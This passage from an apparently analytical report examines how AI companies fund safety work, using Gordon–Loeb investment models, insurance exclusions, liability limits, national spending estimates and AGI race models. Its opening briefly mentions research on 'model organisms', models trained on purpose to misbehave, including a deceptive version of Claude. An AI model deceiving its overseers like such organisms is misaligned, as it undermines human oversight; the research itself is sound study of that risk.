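Published papers are easier to count. Delaney, Guest and Williams, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, counted them in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024). They gathered the papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024, and sorted 80 of them by approach. They found few or no papers on three subjects: the safety of many AI systems interacting, the design of systems that are safe from the start, and "model organisms",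 which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the result, like Hubinger's deceptive version of Claude. They did not expect the companies' incentives to study these subjects to grow much.

The count of papers comes closer than any compute figure to showing which long-horizon questions companies neglect, but it is a poor measure of effort. A paper counts once whether it took two people a month or twenty people a year, and a company that publishes freely looks more diligent than one that withholds its results. The think tank's researchers point out that secrecy is sometimes justified, because a paper on a safeguard can help people get around it. The count also stops in mid-2024, before most of the events in this section.

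### Anthropic's changes in November 2026

The staff transfers that Amodei announced on 30 November cover two groups at Anthropic. Dozens of technical employees had moved earlier, mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training (the first and largest stage of building a model) and inference (running finished models). The further group of more than 100 includes some senior team leaders, Mathur reports. Together the two groups outnumber the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai had found at Anthropic. Either the company has roughly doubled its safety staff or, as it says, the estimate was far too low.

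These people had been building and running stronger models, so the transfers took staff away from capability work. Their new projects cover alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Only alignment, the effort to make a model's behaviour fit human values and intentions, is likely to include much long-horizon research, and Anthropic has not said how many people went to each area. On security, Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Preventing the theft of a dangerous model protects the public, but it also protects the company's most valuable property, so even a company with no interest in safety would pay for much of this work.

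The training delay runs from November to January. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d’IA*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. He considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. For a company with a three-month lead, six weeks would be half of it. Postponing a run also removes compute from the research total, so safety's share rises even if no safety team receives an extra chip.

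Anthropic also announced a 14-day wait before it uses newly trained models to help develop their successors, but reports differ on how firm this is. Scripps News says the company will implement the wait, while Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* says it "plans to experiment" with one, and adds that Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. The company's own text, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), supports the more cautious reading for the package as a whole. It describes Anthropic's actions as first steps towards voluntarily following Amodei's proposed framework, "steps which we hope to formalize over time". A company can reverse steps like these as quickly as it took them, and the OpenAI team is an example of such a reversal.

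### Money, and how much of it is compliance

Anthropic did not give a dollar figure for safety spending in the share prospectus it filed in October, nor did it explain how it decides to divide its compute. Under ordinary accounting, safety researchers' salaries would probably be counted as research and development, and the cost of filtering customers' requests as part of the cost of serving them, so an investor could not calculate total safety spending from the accounts.

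A prospectus would be a good place to disclose a compute figure, because investors can sue if the figure is false. Dean and Larsen propose starting compute disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then moving them to financial filings or another channel where misreporting carries real liability.

Epoch AI put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. If safety research took 3 to 6% of that, it cost about $300 million to $600 million in three months. This rough estimate extrapolates from one week in July to the whole quarter, assumes that every chip is equally expensive, and leaves out salaries, which may be the larger part of the cost of safety research. It could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Even so, it is several times the $71 million in new commitments that METR announced over half a year,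 and Anthropic raised $81 billion from its share listing in November, according to KTVU. A shortage of money is therefore unlikely to be what limits Anthropic's safety share. Shortages of skilled people and chips, and the fear of falling behind, seem more plausible limits.

None of these figures separates compliance from long-horizon research. Anthropic's 6% could include tests that a state law requires, and Glass.ai's 373 people could include staff who write reports for regulators. Anthropic has one framework for compliance and another that is voluntary, but it has not said how many hours or dollars go into each. An outsider could not work out the split from a list of projects either, because it depends on which work the company would stop if the law were repealed.

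A company's total safety spending doesn't show how much goes to long-horizon research. With its $85 million, the example company could fund the compliance package, both product safeguards, and the oversight pilot for $80 million. Alternatively, it could replace agent monitoring with the theoretical research, for a total of $75 million. Its published safety spending would be nearly the same, but long-horizon research would receive $5 million under the first plan and $25 million under the second.

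## Putting a value on losses that are avoided

The example company's two plans differ only in whether it buys agent monitoring for $25 million or theoretical research for $20 million. To judge the monitoring, the company has to estimate the losses it would prevent, but prevented losses don't appear in its accounts. If customers misuse a model and the company pays $500 million as a result, the accounts show the payment, but if a safeguard stops the misuse, they show only the cost of the safeguard. The company may keep a log of blocked requests, but most of those requests would have caused no loss, and nobody can tell from the log which one would have cost $500 million.

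A short period without losses is weak evidence that safeguards work. With a 10% yearly chance of loss, a company has an 81% chance of getting through two years without one. If safeguards cut the yearly chance to 4%, this rises to 92%, so two years without a loss are only about 1.14 times as likely with working safeguards as with useless ones. To value a safeguard, a company has to estimate what would have happened without it.

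### What the two safeguards are worth

The misuse safeguards cost $20 million and lower the yearly chance of a $500 million loss by 6 percentage points. This avoids an expected loss of $30 million a year, or $60 million over the two-year budget. Monitoring costs $25 million and lowers the yearly chance of a $400 million loss by 5 points, which avoids an expected $40 million over two years. The company therefore avoids $3.00 of expected loss for each dollar it spends on misuse safeguards and $1.60 for each dollar it spends on monitoring.

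Since nobody can check these estimates, it helps to calculate how low they could be before each measure stopped paying for itself. The misuse safeguards break even if they lower the yearly chance of a loss by only 2 percentage points, or if the loss is only $167 million, so the company could have overestimated their benefit threefold without losing money. Monitoring has much less room for error, because it needs a reduction of a little over 3 points, or a loss of $250 million, to break even.

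Adding the $60 million to the $40 million also assumes that the misuse safeguards and monitoring prevent different losses. That may be wrong, because a customer could misuse an AI agent. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, treats independent protections against the same loss as multipliers on its chance. The misuse safeguards leave 40% of the original chance, and monitoring leaves 37.5%. If both protected against the same $500 million loss, the misuse safeguards would lower its yearly chance from 10% to 4%, and monitoring would lower it again to 1.5%. Monitoring would then avoid $12.5 million in expected losses a year, or $25 million over two years, which equals its cost. It would be worth less than it costs if the same trick defeated both protections.

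### How much to spend on one danger

The company could pay less than the listed price for a weaker version of the misuse package, or more for a stronger one. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built the standard model for this kind of choice. They designed it for computer security but said it could also help with protecting other assets.

In the model, an attack occurs with probability *t* and costs the firm *λ* if it succeeds. Without further spending, it succeeds with probability *v*, the firm's vulnerability. Writing *L* for *tλ*, the expected loss is *vL*. If the firm spends *z* on security, the chance of success falls to *S*(*z*, *v*). The firm wants to maximise the loss it avoids minus what it spends:

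$$[v - S(z,v)]\,L - z.$$

Gordon and Loeb assume that extra spending always helps, that each dollar helps less than the one before, and that no finite sum brings the chance to zero. The best spend *z*\* is then the point where one more dollar avoids exactly one dollar of expected loss:

$$-\frac{\partial S}{\partial z}(z^*,v)\,L = 1.$$

If even the first dollar avoids less than a dollar, the firm should spend nothing.

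To get an actual figure, the firm needs a formula for *S*. Gordon and Loeb study two classes of function, in which *α* and *β* describe how well the money works:

$$S_I = \frac{v}{(\alpha z+1)^{\beta}}, \qquad S_{II} = v^{\alpha z+1}.$$

For the example company, treat an attempt at misuse as certain, so that *L* is $500 million and *v* is the 10% yearly chance of loss. Let the chance after spending *z* million dollars a year be 0.1/(0.15*z* + 1), which belongs to class I. The 0.15 is invented, but it fits the project table, since the package's $10 million a year brings the chance down to 4%. The company's yearly cost, counting both the remaining expected loss and the spending, is in millions

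$$\frac{50}{0.15z+1} + z.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives (0.15*z* + 1)² = 7.5, so the best spend is about $11.6 million a year. The remaining chance of loss is then about 3.7%.

Raising its spending from $10 million to $11.6 million would cut the company's yearly cost only slightly, from $30 million to about $29.85 million. The cost curve is nearly flat around the best spend, so a manager who comes within a million or two of it has done well enough.

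The shape of the curve matters more. A class II curve can also start at 10% and reach 4% at $10 million a year, but its best spend is about $16.6 million. The company's two estimates fit both curves. To choose between them, the company would need to know what a smaller or larger package achieves, perhaps by letting testers attack several versions of the filter.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) turns the model into a procedure that needs no calculus. In its example, a fictional appliance maker estimates the value of each of its databases and the chance of a breach, then adds $1 million of spending at a time until the next million would avoid less than $1 million of expected loss. With the class I curve, the eleventh million avoids $1.13 million of expected loss, the twelfth $1.01 million and the thirteenth $0.91 million, so the company would stop at $12 million.

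The procedure still depends on knowing how much each extra million reduces the risk, and *Investing in Cybersecurity* acknowledges that there is no sure way to know this. The appliance maker should spend $4 million on a $100 million database with a 20% chance of a breach, but only $3 million on an equally valuable one with an 80% chance. The riskier database gets less because of an assumption that spending reduces risk faster on the weakest databases, where a few cheap repairs remove most of the danger.

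High vulnerability can also be a reason to spend nothing. With one class II curve and a $400,000 loss, Gordon and Loeb find that the firm should spend nothing on a database if its vulnerability is below about 10% or above about 70%, because the safest databases need little protection and the most exposed cost too much to fix. Similarly, a developer with a small budget might do more good by protecting a tool with fewer ways in than by protecting an open chat service that thousands of people attack every day.

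### The 37% limit and its exceptions

Gordon and Loeb proved that for both classes of function the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/*e* of the expected loss, or about 37%. For the misuse danger, the expected loss is $50 million a year, so the limit is $18.4 million a year. The percentage applies to the expected loss, not to the $500 million that a successful attack would cost. In class I with *β* = 1, the case used above, the limit is lower, at 25% of the expected loss, or $12.5 million a year.

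Lelarge gives a short proof that covers many more functions. Write *p*(*z*) for the chance of loss after spending *z*, and *p*\* for its value at the best spend. The proof requires *p* to be log-convex, which means that each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining chance than the dollar before. The logarithm of the expected loss then lies on or above its tangent at *z*\*. By the condition for the best spend, that tangent has a slope of −1/(*Lp*\*). Following it back to zero spending gives

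$$\log(Lv) \ge \log(Lp^*) + \frac{z^*}{Lp^*}.$$

With *u* standing for *z*\*/(*Lp*\*), this rearranges to

$$z^* \le u\,e^{-u}\,vL \le \frac{vL}{e},$$

because *ue*⁻ᵘ is never larger than 1/*e*, its value at *u* = 1. Baryshnikov proved the same result independently, according to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022).

Both proofs cover only log-convex functions. Gordon and Loeb had left open whether the limit holds for every function that meets their assumptions, and counterexamples show that it doesn't. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson credits the first counterexamples to Kjell Hausken, who dropped some of the original assumptions, including diminishing returns. Willemson kept all of the assumptions and found cases where the best spend comes arbitrarily close to 50% of the expected loss.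 When he relaxed one condition on the smoothness of the curve, the best spend could approach 100%.

In an extreme case, a company could completely remove a danger with an expected loss of $50 million by spending $45 million, with each million reducing the expected loss by almost as much as the one before. Every million avoids about $1.1 million in expected losses, so the company should spend nearly all of the $45 million, or about 90% of the expected loss. The last few million remove a growing percentage of the small remaining chance of loss, so the curve is not log-convex and the proof does not apply.

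Start-up costs can also push the best total spend above the limit. If the company must pay $8 million a year for a response team before its misuse filter does any good, the best total spend becomes $19.6 million, above the $18.4 million limit, and the package is still worth buying. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge this, and assume that a firm already has some security staff and is only adding to their work. A developer building a monitoring system from nothing does not fit that assumption.

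Lelarge gives some reason to expect the curve to be log-convex in ordinary cases. It has this shape if protections work independently and a firm can buy them in small amounts, taking the best value first. Misuse filters may come close to meeting these conditions. Monitoring probably doesn't, because an alarm has little value until someone is on duty to answer it. For most product safeguards, it is reasonable to ask for a better explanation when spending reaches 37%, but that figure is a poor reason to refuse the money.

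Gordon and Loeb's model does not cover long-horizon research, so the 37% limit does not apply to the theoretical research. They exclude catastrophic losses because a decision-maker facing one would care about more than the average loss. Their model also covers a single period, so it cannot account for a project whose benefits arrive ten years later.

### Adding reputation and capability

A safeguard may bring benefits besides the losses it prevents. In *The Return on Investment in AI Ethics*, Bevilacqua, Berente and colleagues propose the Holistic Return on Ethics framework, which adds up three kinds of return. Economic returns are direct, such as new revenue or an avoided fine. Reputational returns come from the trust of customers, staff, investors and governments. Capability returns come from skills and tools the company can reuse. The framework discounts all three, subtracts the investment,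 and divides the result by the investment.

In the paper's example, a company with revenue of $100 million pays $1 million for a platform to manage AI risks. The platform saves it from a fine of $6 million in the second year. Avoiding the fine is worth $5.4 million after discounting, so the return is 440%. Good press worth $0.5 million raises the return to 485%. The company then pays another $0.3 million to use the platform in software testing, which saves $0.5 million, and the return falls to 385%.

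Bevilacqua and colleagues call the example oversimplified, and its largest number is the weakest because the example treats the maximum fine as certain. If the company had only a 20% chance of paying that fine, the first return would be 8% instead of 440%, and if the chance were below about 18.5%, the platform would lose money. The fall from 485% to 385% is also misleading, since a manager who ranked proposals by percentage return would reject the extra $0.3 million of spending even though it leaves the company $150,000 better off.

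Adding a separate figure for reputational damage can count the same money twice. A $500 million misuse loss would presumably include revenue lost when customers leave afterwards. *Investing in Cybersecurity* likewise includes lost sales and lawsuits in the cost of a breach. If the example company has done the same, it has already counted most of the reputational benefit of preventing the loss, and could add only separate gains, such as revenue from a customer who signs because the safeguards exist.

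The evidence on reputation is thin. Bevilacqua and colleagues cite an IBM report in which nearly 70% of employees said they would be more likely to accept a job with an environmentally and socially responsible employer. This result reflects stated intentions about a much broader subject than AI safety, so it can't be used to estimate the monetary value of a misuse filter.

Several of the same researchers later interviewed 34 managers from a range of sectors about how they justify this spending (Ganapini, Berente and colleagues, 2025, *Making Sense of AI Ethics and Governance Investments*). Some managers cited their company's values, and others cited financial benefits such as compliance, lower risk or a stronger market position. The financial justification tended to produce concrete action, but it could be short-sighted and look insincere, which damages the trust the company hopes to earn.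 The values-based justification involved senior executives and a longer view, but often lacked a clear plan.

Ganapini and colleagues sensibly recommend combining the two, though their interviews cover how managers explain their spending, not whether it paid off. Their findings also suggest why long-horizon research has trouble winning a budget. It produces no early financial return, and appealing to values does not help a company choose which research to fund.

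IBM employs three of the framework paper's five authors and two of the interview study's five. The framework paper also uses press coverage of IBM's own ethics tools as an example of an indirect return. IBM hosts the *ROI in AI Ethics Framework Calculator*, which has inputs for returns, costs and a discount factor but none for the probability of a fine or other loss. A careful user can multiply each avoided loss by its probability before entering it. None of this makes the framework wrong, but its inventors admit that it is "not backed by data", so it works better as a checklist of possible benefits than as a way to calculate them.

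### Whether insurers have put a price on AI risk

An insurer has its own money at stake, so its premiums could provide an outside estimate of the avoided loss. If an insurer charged the expected loss plus 25% for costs and profit, fully covering the example company's misuse loss would cost $62.5 million a year without safeguards and $25 million with them. The company could divide the $37.5 million difference by 1.25 to calculate the avoided loss of $30 million, provided it knew the insurer's markup.

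In 2025 and 2026, though, many insurers were trying to exclude AI risk from their policies. Broad exclusions were spreading by December 2025, and one type was called "absolute", according to Bloomberg Government's *Policyholders Should Negotiate to Limit AI Exclusions at Renewal* (2025). In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard forms much of the American industry uses, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, which cover claims that a business has injured someone or damaged property. The exclusions would apply to almost any chatbot, because the forms define generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses, including text, images and code (Big "I", *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*).

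Some insurers go further. Dubose and Van Houten (2026), in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, quote a clause that removes cover for any claim "in any way involving" the policyholder's actual or alleged use of generative AI. The wording is as broad as they say, though they work on recovering money from insurers and so have reason to stress the danger. If a shop used a chatbot to draw up its cleaning rota, it might lose cover for a claim by someone who slipped on its wet floor.

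We cannot work out from an exclusion what the risk would cost to insure. Lam, whose company drafts such clauses, told Carrier Management (2026) that an insurer has to be willing to accept a risk for the premium it collects. An insurer that adds an exclusion is therefore unwilling to cover AI at its present price, but it might cover it for 5% more, or refuse at any price because it cannot estimate the risk. It is also unclear how common the exclusions are. Jones Day (2026) notes that the Verisk form is optional, and Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that Lam did not know how many insurers had adopted it.

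Policies that do cover AI are not much more informative. The law firm Fenwick explains that older policies often covered AI losses without mentioning them, for example when a cyber policy paid for a data breach that involved an AI system. A single premium covered the AI risk along with the other risks, so nobody can separate out its price. Insurers have begun to address AI explicitly, sometimes by covering it but more often by excluding it. Explicit cover with its own premium would be the most useful evidence, though the premium would reflect only the kinds of loss the policy covers, up to its limit.

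Insurance exclusions change what a safeguard is worth to the company that buys it. If insurance would have paid $300 million of the $500 million misuse loss, the company stood to lose only $200 million. The safeguards would then have saved it $24 million over two years, slightly more than their $20 million cost, unless its premium also depended on them. Once the insurer excludes AI, the safeguards save the company the full $60 million. The public faces the same danger in both cases, but the exclusion gives the company a much stronger reason to prevent it.

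### A legal loss of known size

Anthropic's copyright settlement is one of the few large AI losses with a known dollar amount. Authors sued the company for downloading their books from pirate libraries, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. This was a legal failure rather than a safety failure, and no misuse filter or agent monitor would have prevented it.

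Prevention can cost far less than a settlement like this one. Suppose that buying and scanning a lawful copy of each book would have cost $50, or $25 million in all. That spending would have been worthwhile if it reduced the chance of the $1.5 billion loss by at least 1.7 percentage points, a calculation that doesn't require the Gordon–Loeb model.

However, no manager knew the second figure in advance. American copyright law sets damages at $750 or more per work in most cases, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 500,000 books, that is $375 million to $75 billion, though a company that won in court would have paid nothing. The settlement was near the low end of that range.

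One settlement also doesn't show how often such losses occur. It does suggest that the example company's $500 million is a reasonable size for a serious loss at an AI developer. If the misuse loss were as large as the settlement, equally effective safeguards would avoid $180 million over two years instead of $60 million.

### Why averages mislead when losses are rare and large

A company with a 10% yearly chance of a $500 million loss has a true average loss of $50 million a year, but the average in its own records will often be different. Assuming at most one loss a year, it has a 35% chance of seeing none in ten years, which would suggest an average of zero. It has a 39% chance of seeing exactly one, which gives the right average, and a 26% chance of seeing two or more, which makes the average look at least twice as high as it is.

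Rarer losses are even harder to value. A 1% yearly chance of a $5 billion loss has the same $50 million average, but about nine in ten companies facing that risk would see no such loss in a decade. There are also too few frontier developers for researchers to pool their records, as they did with hospitals, and AI models change so quickly that a ten-year record would mostly describe systems nobody uses any more. Attackers change too, and Maryland Smith's (2026) report on a new budgeting paper that builds on the Gordon–Loeb model includes a warning that AI has made cyberattacks larger and more frequent.

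So far, each danger has had a single possible loss. Real incidents vary in size, and the largest can dominate the average. A common way to model this is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an incident costs more than *x* is (*m*/*x*)ᵃ, where *m* is the smallest loss and *a* measures how quickly large losses become rare. The average loss is *am*/(*a* − 1) if *a* is above 1, and has no finite value otherwise. With a smallest loss of $10 million, the average is very sensitive to *a*:

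| Value of *a* | Average loss per incident | Expected number above $100 million in 20 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $30 million | 0.6 |
| 1.2 | $60 million | 1.3 |
| 1.1 | $110 million | 1.6 |
| 1.0 | No finite average | 2.0 |

A company that has recorded 20 incidents, one of them above $100 million, could not tell which row describes it. Yet a safeguard that prevents one incident is worth almost four times as much in the third row as in the first. Nobody knows whether AI losses follow this pattern, but a company that averages its past incidents assumes that no future incident will be much worse than the worst it has seen.

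Losses can also come in clusters. The original model treats the chance of an attack as fixed, while *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) allows for clustering. This is realistic for AI misuse, because someone who finds a way past a filter can post it online for others to copy. A 1-in-30 yearly chance of three $500 million losses has the same $50 million average as a 1-in-10 chance of one. A budget based on the average would therefore be the same for both, even though a company with $1 billion in reserve would survive the single loss but not the cluster.

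For the two product safeguards, the company can manage this uncertainty by trying several estimates and seeing whether the decision changes. The misuse safeguards are worth buying under most of those estimates. Monitoring is worth buying if it protects against losses that the misuse safeguards would miss. The company could investigate this by reviewing past incidents to see which of the two would have caught each one.

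This method is of little use for judging the theoretical research, because the company still has nothing to check its estimate of the risk reduction against. If the $20 million research lowered the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, it would avoid $100 million of expected loss, a better return than either safeguard offers. It would break even at 1 in 500,000, and at 1 in a million it would cost more than the loss it avoided. The $10 trillion is also far more than the company could ever pay, so nearly all of the avoided loss would have fallen on other people.

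## Losses that fall on others, and the research companies leave unfunded

An external loss is the part of a loss that falls on people outside the organisation that caused it. Suppose criminals use the example company's model to rob bank customers, and the company repays half of what the customers lost. The other half is an external loss. The customers may be left with it because they cannot prove that the model caused it, or because the law gives them no claim. A legislature can fix both problems, but it can do much less when a company owes more than it can pay.

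### What a company has reason to prevent

The theoretical research costs $20 million and is worth $100 million to society. Suppose the example company is worth $50 billion. A catastrophe could cost its shareholders all of that but no more, so research that lowers the chance of one by 1 in 100,000 is worth only $0.5 million to them. A company that cared only about its own money would not fund the research, even though society would gain five times the cost. For the company to break even, the research would have to lower the chance by 1 in 2,500, which is 200 times the reduction needed for society to break even.

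Shavell analysed this gap in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone is judgment-proof if they cannot pay everything a court orders them to pay. A person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000, because that is all they can lose.

In Shavell's model, a party spends *x* on care, an accident happens with probability *p*(*x*), and the accident costs *ℓ*. Society is best off when *x* + *p*(*x*)*ℓ* is as small as possible. Under strict liability, the party must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. If it has assets *y*, smaller than *ℓ*, and cares only about averages, it minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. The two best levels of care satisfy

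$$-p'(x)\,\ell = 1 \quad\text{(society)}, \qquad -p'(x)\,y = 1 \quad\text{(the party)}.$$

This is Gordon and Loeb's condition again, with the party's assets in place of the loss. If misuse could cost its victims $5 billion instead of $500 million, the best spend for society on the previous section's misuse curve would be about $51 million a year. A company with assets of $500 million would still spend $11.6 million, and one with less than about $67 million in assets would spend nothing.

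Limited assets also affect whether a company takes on a dangerous activity at all. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. A developer deciding whether to train a dangerous model is in much the same position.

The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where a company pays only if it took less than the proper care. Meeting the standard removes all liability, which is a stronger incentive than a slightly lower chance of having to pay. On the misuse curve, a company with at least $1.25 billion, a quarter of the possible loss, would choose to spend the full $51 million. But the example company's $50 billion is only half a percent of the catastrophe's $10 trillion cost, and a court would struggle to find the company negligent for not funding theoretical research that might have failed.

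Companies have little reason to insure against harm they could never pay for. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. For the example company and a $10 trillion loss, that share would be 99.5%. A government could require insurance or a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds drawbacks in both. Asset requirements can shut out small firms whose work is worthwhile, and insurance can make firms less careful if the insurer cannot observe their precautions. Either might help with an AI accident that costs a few billion dollars. But no developer has the assets to cover a $10 trillion catastrophe, and insurers have been excluding even ordinary claims that involve AI.

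The calculation leaves out the company's own staff, who could also die in a catastrophe. If, for example, a catastrophe would kill all 5,000 of them and the company valued each life at $10 million, the research would be worth another $0.5 million to the company. That brings the total to $1 million, which is still a twentieth of the cost.

### How much society should spend

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, estimates the right level of spending for a whole country. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes it as given that companies will build advanced AI, and treats the danger as a single chance of extinction at the end of a period of about ten years. People have income *y*, spend *x* of it on reducing the risk and consume the rest. They choose *x* to maximise

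$$u(y-x) + [1-\delta(x)]\,\beta V, \qquad \delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha x}.$$

Here *u* is the benefit people get from consumption, *V* is the value of the rest of their lives, and *β* discounts *V* because it comes later. The risk is *δ*₀ if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove a fraction *φ* of that risk, and *α* determines how quickly.

Jones sets the risk at 1% and assumes that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total risk. He values a life at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use, and gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years.

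| Change to Jones's baseline | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, but zero in a third of them, where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

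The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with Jones's inputs. At a GDP of $85,000 per person, spending that share for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person. The spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, and at $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000 per person. The equation in his March 2025 draft seems to compare one year of spending, instead of ten, with the whole benefit. If all ten years are counted, the baseline inputs justify no spending, and more than a third of the simulations would give zero spending.

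Large spending is still justified if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At a 5% risk, the equation with ten years of costs gives about 8% of GDP. At a 1% risk with one future generation included, it gives about 5% of GDP.

The most disputable assumption is that the spending would remove half of the removable risk. Nobody has spent anything like a year's GDP on AI safety, so there is no evidence for this. If the spending removed only a fifth, the 8% would fall to zero. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Growiec and Prettner, avoids the question by estimating what people would pay to be certain of avoiding the risk. They would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, even with the low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world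 underinvests colossally in AI safety, but people's willingness to pay for certain safety doesn't show that anyone can provide it.

Jones's curve may also be too pessimistic about small sums. With his baseline inputs, the first $20 million lowers the risk of extinction by about 1 in 400 million. If a life is valued at $10 million, that spending would need to lower the risk by about 1 in 165 million for the benefit to Americans alone to justify it. A well-chosen early project could plausibly do that, because researchers can try the cheapest good ideas first. Funding the theoretical research could therefore be justified even if spending 8% of GDP is not.

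In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They consider a set of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They expect these measures to cut at least 0.1 percentage points from the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people.

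Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the measures would save an average of about 181,500 American lives. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion, well above the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefit much larger relative to the cost.

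The reduction of 0.1 points is again a judgment. They defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This clarifies the claim but provides no evidence for it. Most of the total would also go to pandemic measures. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion, so the whole set could be justified even if the AI spending achieved nothing.

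Taken separately, though, the AI portion needs to reduce risk only slightly to justify its cost. With the same conservative values, $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. The example company's research supposedly achieves almost two-thirds of that reduction for $20 million, so either its estimate is very optimistic or $10 billion of good research would be an excellent investment.

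Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out the value of people who might live in the future. They argue that a policy built on that value would require extreme sacrifices and voters would reject it. About 80% of the life-years saved by the measures they propose belong to Americans already alive, so voters have a selfish reason to support the spending.

Governments can also overlook losses that fall on others. An American analysis that counts only American lives leaves out most of the people at risk. Shulman and Thornley describe a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 points, which would cost the United States more than it gained but which a group of countries could sensibly fund together. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. At Anthropic's rate of spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a 1% tax would raise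 about $400 million a year from that company alone, enough for twenty projects the size of the theoretical research.

### How competition changes the incentive

Companies would neglect losses that fall on others even if they had no rivals, and competition gives them another reason to spend less on safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or outperform people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster. As more firms join the race, each puts a larger share into speed, and the resulting AGI is more likely to be disastrous.

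Once there are more than a certain number of firms, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. In an invented example, two companies are each worth $50 billion, a catastrophe would destroy both, and being first is worth $10 billion. If only one races, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, which gives the other an expected loss of $10 billion. If both race, they hurry and the chance rises to 25%. Each then has a 37.5% chance of winning safely, worth $3.75 billion on average, and an expected loss of $12.5 billion from catastrophe, for a net expected loss of $8.75 billion. This is less than the $10 billion it would expect to lose by not racing, so each company races if it expects the other to.

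Neither company would race alone, because its expected gain of $8 billion would be less than its expected loss of $10 billion. If one could prove it was staying out, the other would stop too. The researchers likewise find that a firm that credibly commits to more safety can lead its rivals to slow down. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this is why some firms ask for regulation that binds the whole industry.

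Other models give more varied results. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two profit-seeking firms can slow down without government help, and evenly matched firms pause when their capabilities are only a little ahead of what is safe. But safety advances at a fixed rate in their model, so it can't be used to study who pays for safety research. In *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), Choi, Jeon and Menicucci find that firms may rush to release a product or hold back to learn from a rival's experiments at the rival's expense.

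*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. We can't estimate from a simple game how much a real developer would cut from its safety budget, but the result suggests that trailing companies are a concern as well as leading ones.

Competition also affects how much research is worth. The estimated reduction of 1 in 100,000 from the theoretical research assumes that every developer uses the result. If the example company kept it secret, and was one of five developers equally likely to build the dangerous system, the reduction would be only 1 in 500,000. The value to society would fall from $100 million to $20 million, the same as the research cost. An outside funder can require publication, which a company trying to stay ahead may resist.

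### Paying for work that others would have funded

Governments and philanthropists can pay for research that companies neglect, but they can also waste money on work that companies would have done anyway. Counterfactual funding is what others would have spent on a project if a given funder had not paid for it. If a company would have paid the full cost, a grant saves the company money and may add nothing to safety.

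Suppose a foundation has $20 million and could fund either the misuse safeguards or the theoretical research. The safeguards avoid $60 million of expected loss, but if there is a 90% chance that the company would buy them itself, the grant adds only $6 million on average. If there is a 5% chance that someone else would pay for the research, funding it adds $95 million on average. The research remains the better choice unless its estimated benefit is almost sixteen times too high. An error that large is quite possible because nobody can check the estimate, so the argument favours neglected research but is not conclusive.

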